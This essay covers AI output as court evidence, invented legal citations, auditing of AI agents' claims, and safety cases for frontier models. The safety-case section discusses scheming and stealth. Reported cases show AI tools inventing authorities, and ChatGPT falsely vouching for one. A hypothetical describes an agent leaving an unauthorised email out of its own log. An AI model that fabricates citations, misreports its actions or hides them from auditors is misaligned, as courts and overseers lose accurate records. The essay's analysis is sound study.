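In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case also from 2024, the judge excluded a phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI software. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he found that the software showed what its model predicted should be in the picture rather than what had happened, and that the risk of prejudice outweighed the video's value as evidence. The jury could still see the original recording, so excluding the sharpened copy removed very little real information.

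Courts have accepted complicated software when there was better evidence that it worked. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixed from several people, although the defence could not examine its source code. Validation studies supported the program, and its developer testified at trial and could be cross-examined.

New York and Washington State use an older test, based mainly on whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. These decisions therefore don't interpret Rule 702, but the judges considered many of the same issues.

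### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 refers to witnesses, and a program isn't a witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, accepts that the rule applies when a human expert relies on AI. Whether it applies is less clear when a party offers the output alone, or through someone who merely "pressed the button". National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) describes current practice as fairly lax. A party offering an AI-generated damages projection usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on its reliability.

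The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. As quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), the rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", for which National Law Review gives thermometers and scales as examples.

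The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on the draft rule. The Department of Justice, which has a seat on the committee, cast the only vote against. The judiciary published the draft on 15 August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. The committee had received 59 written comments by then, of which 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

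### Too broad and too narrow

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, told the committee that the rule was too broad. According to National Law Review, the association feared that the rule would make it harder to admit evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics warned that parties would need expensive technical experts, which would favour the richer side, or that lawyers would use reliability hearings to delay cases.

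Others thought the rule was too narrow. It applied only when a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence, so it did not cover a fake video that someone presented as real.

Both objections can be right, because a rule can cover too many kinds of machine and still leave out the dispute that people worry about most.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a different problem, that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters were similarly concerned that a rule for admitting AI output without an expert might seem to invite lawyers to do without one. The committee says in its revised note that this is not the intention, but lawyers will consider any cheaper option the rule allows.

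The Department of Justice and Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Department said in May that parties were not yet offering AI evidence in court without an expert. Owens replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships from it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of software that works out the phone owner's key contacts.

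This distinction is more useful than the phrase "machine-generated", which covers both a copy of a phone's messages, which anyone can read, and a list of key contacts, which is a conclusion that an analyst would normally have to defend. A shortage of court decisions on the subject would be weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a lawyer who doesn't realise that AI produced the list won't object to it, and no judge will rule on it.

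### The decision of May 2026 and what followed

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. Under this draft, parties would have to give notice before using such evidence and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

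The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This is still so broad that it arguably covers a spreadsheet that forecasts a bakery's sales by drawing a straight line through last year's figures.

The note accompanying the draft lists what judges should consider, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert could still show that the system is reliable by describing how developers trained it and presenting validation studies that found a low error rate.

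The committee decided not to send the revised draft for comment. It planned instead to question AI specialists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether any rule is needed. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* places that meeting in Boston in October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the project is stuck in disputes over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it.

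Rule 707 therefore remains a draft with no legal force. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Until then, judges have to decide how far the existing rules cover AI output.

Even if a rule requires an expert to persuade the judge, the jury might never see that expert, because the revised draft would let a party present the AI's output at trial without one. The other side could attack the output with studies, contrary data or its own expert, but it couldn't cross-examine the program. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a letter from a group that campaigns on civil court rules, asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial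 without a witness to question. A warning seems a poor substitute for questioning a witness, since it doesn't help jurors judge whether a particular estimate is wrong.

### Alleged deepfakes

A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers evidence that one side says was fabricated by AI. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fake. The party offering it would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

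At present, a video can usually go before a jury if a witness says she recognises the people in it. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, described a federal case in Virginia in which the court accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. He expected the draft to change that result, because a person can sincerely recognise someone in a fake. The Department of Justice asked how a challenger could meet the first requirement if good fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that there may be other signs, such as which device the file came from.

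The committee is holding this draft back as well. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 respondents had encountered a deepfake challenge.

### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Between 1984 and 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement as too burdensome. Someone who disputes a computer record in England therefore has to find a reason to doubt it, whereas Rule 707 would put the burden on the party that offers the evidence.

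The Post Office scandal showed how badly the presumption that computers work correctly can fail. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls. The defendants had been poorly placed to prove this because the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

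The presumption fits AI especially poorly. An accounting program that reports a nonexistent shortfall is malfunctioning, but a language model can give a false answer while running exactly as its developers built it to. Proof that the model was "working properly" would therefore be weak evidence that its answer was true.

### The gatecrasher paradox

American law has three main standards of proof. In most civil cases, the claim must be more likely true than not. For some serious matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, the evidence must be clear and convincing. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The first standard seems to mean a probability above 50%, but courts generally avoid attaching percentages to the other two.

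In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example that casts doubt on this reading. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one attendee chosen at random, and there are no tickets or witnesses. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, so on this reading the organiser should win. Yet most people think such a verdict would be unjust. By the same reasoning, the organiser could sue all 1,000 people separately, win every case and collect from the 499 who had already paid.

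Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. If 900 of the 1,000 attendees hadn't paid, there would be a 90% chance that a randomly chosen attendee hadn't. Most people would accept an eyewitness less reliable than that, but many would still object to holding the attendee liable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation is that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the defendant's conduct. If a guard says he saw a man climb the fence, and the man did climb it, the climbing caused the guard to say so. The number of people who paid wasn't caused in that way by what this man did.

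David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher appeal instead to sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the man had paid, the guard probably wouldn't have reported seeing him climb the fence. In the version with 900 gatecrashers, one more payment would have left 899, and the case against him would look almost the same. (In Cohen's original version, one more payment would have brought the chance down to exactly 50%, so the example with 900 makes the point more clearly.)

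They think courts should value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If a court will hold a man liable because other people didn't pay, paying for his ticket does almost nothing to protect him, so the law gives him little reason to pay.

One objection to refusing statistical evidence is that it causes more mistakes. In the second version, holding all 1,000 attendees liable wrongs 100 people, while holding none liable lets off 900 who owe money. Courts also accept eyewitnesses who may be less accurate than the statistic. The objection is strong where nobody could have obtained better evidence. But the rodeo organiser could have issued tickets, and accepting the statistic would give organisers less reason to do so.

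### An AI known only by its accuracy

The paradox matters for an AI whose workings nobody can explain, because the court may have little besides an accuracy rate. Suppose two systems classify each of the 1,000 rodeo attendees as having paid or not, and 900 of the attendees didn't pay. The first system labels everyone a non-payer, so it is right 90% of the time. The second uses video of the gate and correctly classifies 90% of the people who paid and 90% of those who didn't, so it is also right 90% of the time.

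The first system's accusation is based only on the attendance statistic, but the second's depends on what the defendant did at the gate, much like the guard's. A court that knows only that each system is 90% accurate can't tell them apart. Separate error rates for people who paid and people who didn't would reveal the difference, because the first system accuses everyone who paid and the second accuses only 10% of them.

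Even the second system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If only 20 of the 1,000 attendees hadn't paid, it would correctly flag 18 of them but also wrongly flag 98 of the 980 who had, so about 84% of its flags would be false. A court therefore needs to know how common the alleged conduct is among the people the system examined, as well as the system's sensitivity.

The Rule 707 note would let validation studies stand in for an explanation. A single low error rate shouldn't be enough. The studies should report each kind of error separately for cases like the one in court, and someone should be able to identify which facts about this defendant the output depended on. In the bakery's case, that means evidence that the $240,000 figure came from the bakery's own accounts and not from an average for businesses with broken ovens.

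### When can an AI agent's logs support a legal finding?

An AI agent usually leaves a log of its actions, which might serve as evidence. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a court can answer a yes-or-no legal question about specific events from a log only if the log classifies the events in the categories the law uses and records the relation between them that the answer depends on.

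One of his examples is a company with two agents. Agent A may read confidential documents about a planned deal, and agent B may send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that A read a document and B sent a message, both with permission. The legal question is whether information from the document reached the traders. Answering it requires a log that identifies the document as confidential and the trading desk as a forbidden destination for it, and that shows whether B's message drew on what A read.

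Other questions require records of other relations. To show that an agent had valid authority to sign a contract, a log must record who gave the authority, what it covered and whether anyone had withdrawn it before the agent signed. Tamper-proofing the log only shows that nobody changed it afterwards. A record with all the right fields can still be incomplete or false, and Janssen claims only that his two conditions are necessary, not sufficient. He has designed an experiment in which experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of log, but hasn't reported results.

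He is surely right that a log can't by itself prove a connection it doesn't record. But his claim that a log without these features can raise a suspicion and never establish a finding is too strict for a court. Judges and juries draw inferences from logs combined with other evidence. If B's message named the target company and the exact price ten minutes after A read them, and nobody else had access to the document, a civil court could reasonably find that the information had probably leaked. If the message said only "sell", the court would have to guess from the same log whether it had leaked.

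## Can a claim about what the law says be certified?

A damages estimate or an agent's log helps a court decide what happened. Lawyers must also tell the court what the law is, and many now ask an AI. Its answers usually cite a case or a statute, but checking the citation against a database can detect only some of the ways it can fail.

### Five things to check

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks an AI whether they have 30 days to appeal. The AI says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the person hurry, but someone who had sued a private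 company and was wrongly told they had 60 days could lose the right to appeal.

Anyone relying on a legal citation needs to know that the authority exists, that any quotation from it is exact, that it is still good law, that it supports the statement it is cited for, and that it applies to the facts. The answer about the appeal fails only on the last point.

A database can nearly settle whether a case exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. The checker should compare names as well as numbers, because an invented case may carry the volume and page number of a real one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that published error rates for legal AI depend partly on the coverage of the database used to check the citations, since a real case may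 be missing from it.

A program can also confirm that a quotation is exact, but an exact quotation can still mislead if it comes from a dissent or from a passage where the judge summarises an argument before rejecting it.

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated it. According to LLRX (2026), one legal research tool described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A citator would catch that error. Citators are less dependable when a later court undermines a decision without naming it, or rejects one of its points and leaves the rest alone, so somebody then has to read both cases.

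Deciding whether a case supports a statement nearly always takes reading and judgement. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support.

Deciding whether a rule governs the facts requires knowing the right facts and the other rules that might apply. A careful reader of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) would find its exception because the text mentions it, but many exceptions are in a different statute or in a case that the reader has no reason to look up.

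### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten invented authorities in that case.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, and 18 of the 45 authorities didn't exist. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt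 of court.

Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. By its count, 885 of the American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000.

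These cases include only those in which a court noticed the problem, so they don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented authorities. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the total is still rising, but that the number of new cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or some recent decisions may not have reached the researchers yet.

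Some courts have gone beyond fines. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients before it. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that her submissions cited invented cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

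People who are supposed to catch invented authorities have also missed them. Charlotin records that a court annulled a Québec arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent sources.

### How accurate are legal research tools?

Many tools for lawyers retrieve cases and statutes before answering, which should make them less likely to hallucinate. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study tested 2024 products, and both companies have since released new ones.

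*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state's law lets officials recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false claims but found only 29% of the laws, so a "no" from it was weak evidence that a state had no such law.

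The answer key came from a survey by government lawyers, and it also had mistakes. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83% against the original key. Many of its apparent errors were laws that the government lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. Afane and colleagues didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the true gap between those tools and STARA may be smaller than it looks. They also had to shorten the background to each question because Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters.

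Results are better on some other tasks. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 American legal research questions to three specialist tools and ChatGPT. LawSites (2025) reports that all four scored within four points of each other, at or above the level of human lawyers. The test did not include the largest vendors. Scores also depend on whether researchers count false claims or answers that contain at least one. If 3% of an AI's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing an error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) therefore reports error rates for both claims and whole answers.

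*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a test of citation-checking software on legal briefs with deliberately inserted errors. The checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer could still use it to decide what to reread.

Demir tested whether models would indicate that no suitable authority was available. He gave them passages from American judgments with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six chatbot-style models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also rejected the right description in 26% of the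 passages that had one.

The chatbot-style models were mostly inexpensive versions using little reasoning, and none of the models could read the cited case. A real checker could read it, so it should do better. Demir also found that accepting the best chatbot's answer only when a probability model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. The other answers went to a person for review.

### Law written as code

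When a rule is precise enough, a computer can apply it and prove that the result follows. Suppose a benefit is available to anyone whose income is below 20,000 and who has been resident for 12 months. As a formula, with I for yearly income and R for months of residence, the rule is:

eligible if and only if I < 20,000 and R ≥ 12

Ana has an income of 18,500 and has been resident for 14 months. Since 18,500 is less than 20,000 and 14 is at least 12, she is eligible, and a proof assistant could check this. It could also prove general facts about the rule, for instance that nobody with an income of exactly 20,000 qualifies, however long they have lived in the country.

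But the proof assumes that Ana was resident for 14 months. Suppose she spent four of those months abroad caring for her father, but kept her flat and job. She qualifies if those months count, but if they don't, she has only 10 months and doesn't qualify. The formula contains R but no rule for working it out, so the proof can't establish whether she was resident while abroad.

Lawmakers could define the word, perhaps by counting only nights spent in the country. An official could then calculate R from Ana's travel records, and the proof would cover more of the claim. But the rule would also deny her the benefit, which the lawmakers may not have wanted. Lawmakers often leave a word vague so that officials and judges can deal sensibly with cases that nobody foresaw.

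Researchers at the French institute Inria worked with lawyers to develop Catala, a programming language for writing law as code. Programmers put each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer can compare them. The language also lets them write a general rule followed by its exceptions, as is usual in statutes. When the developers used Catala to write out the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's program. A person still has to check that the code, which serves as the specification, matches the statute, and if they differ, the statute is the law.

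Companies sell similar checks for chatbots. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn a policy document, such as an employer's rules on parental leave, into logical rules. A language model translates a chatbot's answer into the same terms, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules. The advertised accuracy of "up to 99%" is Amazon's own figure. Both translations still have to be trusted, because a misread question could produce a valid proof about the wrong employee. An employer can often settle a doubt about its own policy by rewriting it, but it can't rewrite a statute.

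### Does the law already contain the answer?

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this kind of vagueness "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that general words always have clear cases and doubtful ones. In his view, existing law doesn't settle the doubtful cases, so the judge has to choose and partly makes the law by doing so.

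The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He argued that the law includes principles as well as rules, and that even hard cases generally have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused to let him inherit because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that the judges were applying a principle that was already part of the law.

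A follower of Hart can reply that principles conflict and that nothing in the law fixes how much each weighs. One judge in *Riggs* dissented because he thought the statute settled the case in the murderer's favour. Dworkin would answer that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer, any more than it does in history or science.

If Dworkin is right, "Ana has been resident for 12 months" is true or false before any court considers it, and an AI that asserts it may be mistaken. Certifying the claim would then require a checker that can tell better legal arguments from worse ones. Nobody has a reliable one, since experienced judges often disagree about hard cases.

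If Hart is right and Ana's case is a doubtful one, there is not yet a fact about her residence to certify. An AI could still establish that the existing cases leave the question open, or forecast how a court would decide it. Showing that its forecasts are well calibrated would take many similar cases. Once a court whose rulings bind other courts has decided that months spent caring for a relative count, later claimants can cite its judgment as authority.

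Before the ruling in Ana's case, both views support much the same certificate in practice. It should state the facts, cite the closest cases on each side and mark the question as unsettled. Taranukhin and Shwartz apply a similar standard to legal arguments. An argument for changing the law can be warranted even if it loses, provided it states the current law accurately, presents the change as a proposal and discloses the authorities against it.

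### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. They don't certify that the arguments are correct. In most contested cases, lawyers on opposite sides sign incompatible statements about the law, and both can comply with the rule.

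The signature also makes someone personally responsible, which no chatbot can be. The judge in *Flycatcher* held that the lawyer would have violated Rule 11 simply by submitting cases he hadn't read, though she didn't object to the use of AI. Using a respected legal research product is no excuse either. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

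A signature is only as reliable as the inquiry behind it, which the judge can't see. In April 2026 a New York lawyer whose briefs cited nonexistent cases told the court that she manually checked citations against legal databases. The judge found this obviously false in her case, because any such check would have shown that the cases didn't exist, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

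Some authorities want signers to promise more. Demir reports a Texas proposal that would require people who sign court papers to state that their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings aren't fabricated. Court staff could check much of this with a database when a brief arrives. A judge depends more on the signer to have read the cases and considered whether they fit the facts. People who represent themselves also have to sign, and they make up most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. They can look up whether a case exists, but many would struggle to judge whether it applies to them.

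## What would a certificate limited to a stated scope have to contain?

Rule 11 states what a lawyer certifies by signing a court paper. Most claims by AI systems have no such rule, so a certificate for one has to state its own terms.

### A claim about one month of email

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which an AI agent summarises documents for a firm and emails them to people outside it. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". The claim doesn't specify which period it covers, what counts as approval, or which records could show that it is false. It would have the same gaps if the agent made it in a monthly report.

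Under the firm's policy P-7, an email with an attachment may go outside the firm only with a grant, a permission from a separate program called the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

A certificate for the claim that the agent's emails complied with P-7 in March could look like this. It follows Zhao's worksheet and adds rows for the trusted base, assumptions, defeaters (reasons to doubt the claim), expiry and responsibility.

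| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Every email with an attachment that this agent sent outside the firm in March complied with P-7 |
| Scope | This agent, 1–31 March 2026, external emails with attachments |
| Standard | P-7, version 3 |
| Evidence and who produced it | Delivery log (the firm's mail gateway), grant log (the authorization server), activity log (the agent) |
| Checking procedure | Match every delivery to an earlier grant for the same recipient and attachment |
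| Trusted base | The gateway, the server, the teams that run them and export their logs, and the auditor's matching program |
| Assumptions | Every external email passes through the gateway, and each approval came from the account's owner |
| Known defeaters | The server lost an hour of its log, and people may share the agent's email account |
| Verdict | Contradicted by email tx-23 |
| Expiry | No fixed date, but the auditor must reopen the case if the missing log turns up |
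| Who answers for errors | The firm for the records, the auditor for the matching |

This claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. The agent could paste a confidential paragraph into an email to a newspaper, attach nothing, and still comply with P-7. A reader can notice this only because the certificate gives the exact claim and scope.

The firm and the auditor should agree on the claim and the checking procedure before they look at the records. Otherwise, a firm that found an awkward email could then declare the email out of scope. Zhao adapts this precaution from an international standard for auditors who check statements other than past financial accounts. Before accepting such a job, the auditor checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails that test. Legislation may not help much. Article 12 of the EU's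 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Three verdicts

The email tx-19 complied with the policy. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a person had approved a grant for its recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered a matching email four seconds later. But one compliant email is little evidence about the rest of the month. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records include every email in scope and that each one complied.

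A single violation is enough to contradict the claim. For tx-23, the agent logged that a user had clicked to confirm in its chat window, but P-7 requires a grant, and the server has none for the email. The server's log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved one, so the email broke the policy, even though the user may well have wanted to send it.

The agent's log lists no grant for tx-31 either, but the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its data, so nobody can tell whether there was a grant. The verdict for that email is "undetermined" (Zhao's word is "undecidable"). Without tx-23, the verdict on the whole claim would also be undetermined, even if every other email had a matching grant.

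Zhao proves that an auditor who reads only the agent's own log can never support the claim. Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with grants, and logs them. In a second version of March, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so the auditor must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undetermined". An auditor with the gateway's log could tell the two versions apart, because the third email would appear there.

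The proof assumes that the gateway's records are accurate. It shows that support requires an independent record, but it can't show that any real gateway is good enough. Zhao has not yet tested the method.

### Why "undetermined" has to be an option

Customers would usually prefer a plain yes or no. Suppose a company promises a system that answers every question in its scope with a yes or no and a certificate that a sound checker accepts. Anyone could then settle any of those questions by asking the system and checking the certificate. The company has promised a decision procedure for the whole scope, which is a method that always finishes with the right answer. Jülich calls this result the design lemma.

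The company could keep its promise for some questions, such as whether a whole number is prime, because a computer can always decide the answer and produce a certificate for it either way. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A system that always answered that question with a sound certificate would be such a program, so it can't exist. The March emails are a simpler example, since no procedure can recover a grant from a log that no longer exists.

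A company that can't decide every question but always answers yes or no can issue some answers without certificates, treat a failure to prove "yes" as a "no", or remove the difficult questions from its scope. Only the last option keeps a sound certificate behind every answer, but the company then answers fewer questions. With tx-31, answering "no" would mean accusing the firm of a violation because of a lost file, and answering "yes" would let any firm pass its audit by losing its logs.

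A firm may be tempted to lose its records even if the verdict is then "undetermined", because that looks better than "contradicted". Zhao proposes reporting a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict on the claim.

Jülich also wants the system to give its reason whenever it returns "undetermined". It may lack evidence, have found evidence that doesn't qualify under the rules, have run out of computing time, or hold valid certificates for both answers. Someone who knows the reason can tell whether to look for another record or wait for a longer calculation. He warns against judging such systems by how rarely they return "undetermined", because a company might lower that rate either by finding missing records or by excluding the questions it can't answer.

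### Assurance cases

Matching emails to grants is mechanical, but nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. To support a claim that a model is safe enough, engineers write an assurance case. They divide the main claim into narrower ones, explain why these would establish it, and attach evidence to each. They also list the defeaters they know of, which are reasons the argument might fail.

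The March claim would divide into two claims, that the gateway recorded every email in scope and that every recorded email had a grant. If both are true, so is the March claim. A defeater might be that the agent can also fill in web forms, so it could send documents out without using the gateway. The firm could block the forms or restrict the claim to documents sent by email. If it did neither, the assurance case should mark the defeater as open.

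A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use them for the most capable AI models, and developers soon took up the idea. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its board may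 oversee them.

In a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If such harm does require both, lacking either one is enough to rule it out.

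In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument. The reviewers disputed that severe harm requires so much stealth. Faulty software has caused serious damage without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

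Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could carry out deliberate sabotage without concealing it. But DeepMind had supported its premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the two accidents are good evidence against that claim.

Several other gaps correspond to fields in the certificate above. The safety case didn't define "severe harm" or state how long it would remain valid. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has around 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. They also called the case unusually explicit, and outsiders could find these faults only because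 DeepMind had published it.

### Do safety cases invite wishful thinking?

A developer that writes its own safety case wants a particular conclusion, so it will tend to notice the evidence in favour of it. Barrett and colleagues give confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons to distrust such documents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence.

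Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly, which engineers have long called "paper safety". In their view, designers develop a proper case alongside the system, recording each danger and what they did about it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and passing its test flights is only part of the evidence. They think AI developers have adopted the term but mostly write their arguments after training, when a model is nearly ready for release.

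Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the safety case to outsiders who try to show that the system is unsafe. Their own reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the original. They mention that METR, an independent evaluator, has similarly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Writers of safety cases can also list the objections they haven't answered. The table in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as unresolved the objection that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is poor at stealth.

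Outside review seems the stronger response, because a developer that starts its safety case earlier still wants the same conclusion. But four person-months allowed only one round of criticism, with very little contact with DeepMind. AI companies release models quickly, and a review that finishes after the release can't inform the decision. The companies would have to involve reviewers earlier and show them unpublished evidence.

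### Combining certificates

An AI's conclusion often depends on a chain of steps, such as finding a document, reading a figure from it and doing a calculation. Suppose there are ten steps, each certified to have at most a 1% chance of error. The chance that at least one step is wrong can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of error, a rule known as the union bound. That sum is at most 10%, so the chance that all ten steps are right is at least 90%. This holds even if the steps aren't independent. Independence would raise the minimum only slightly, to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%.

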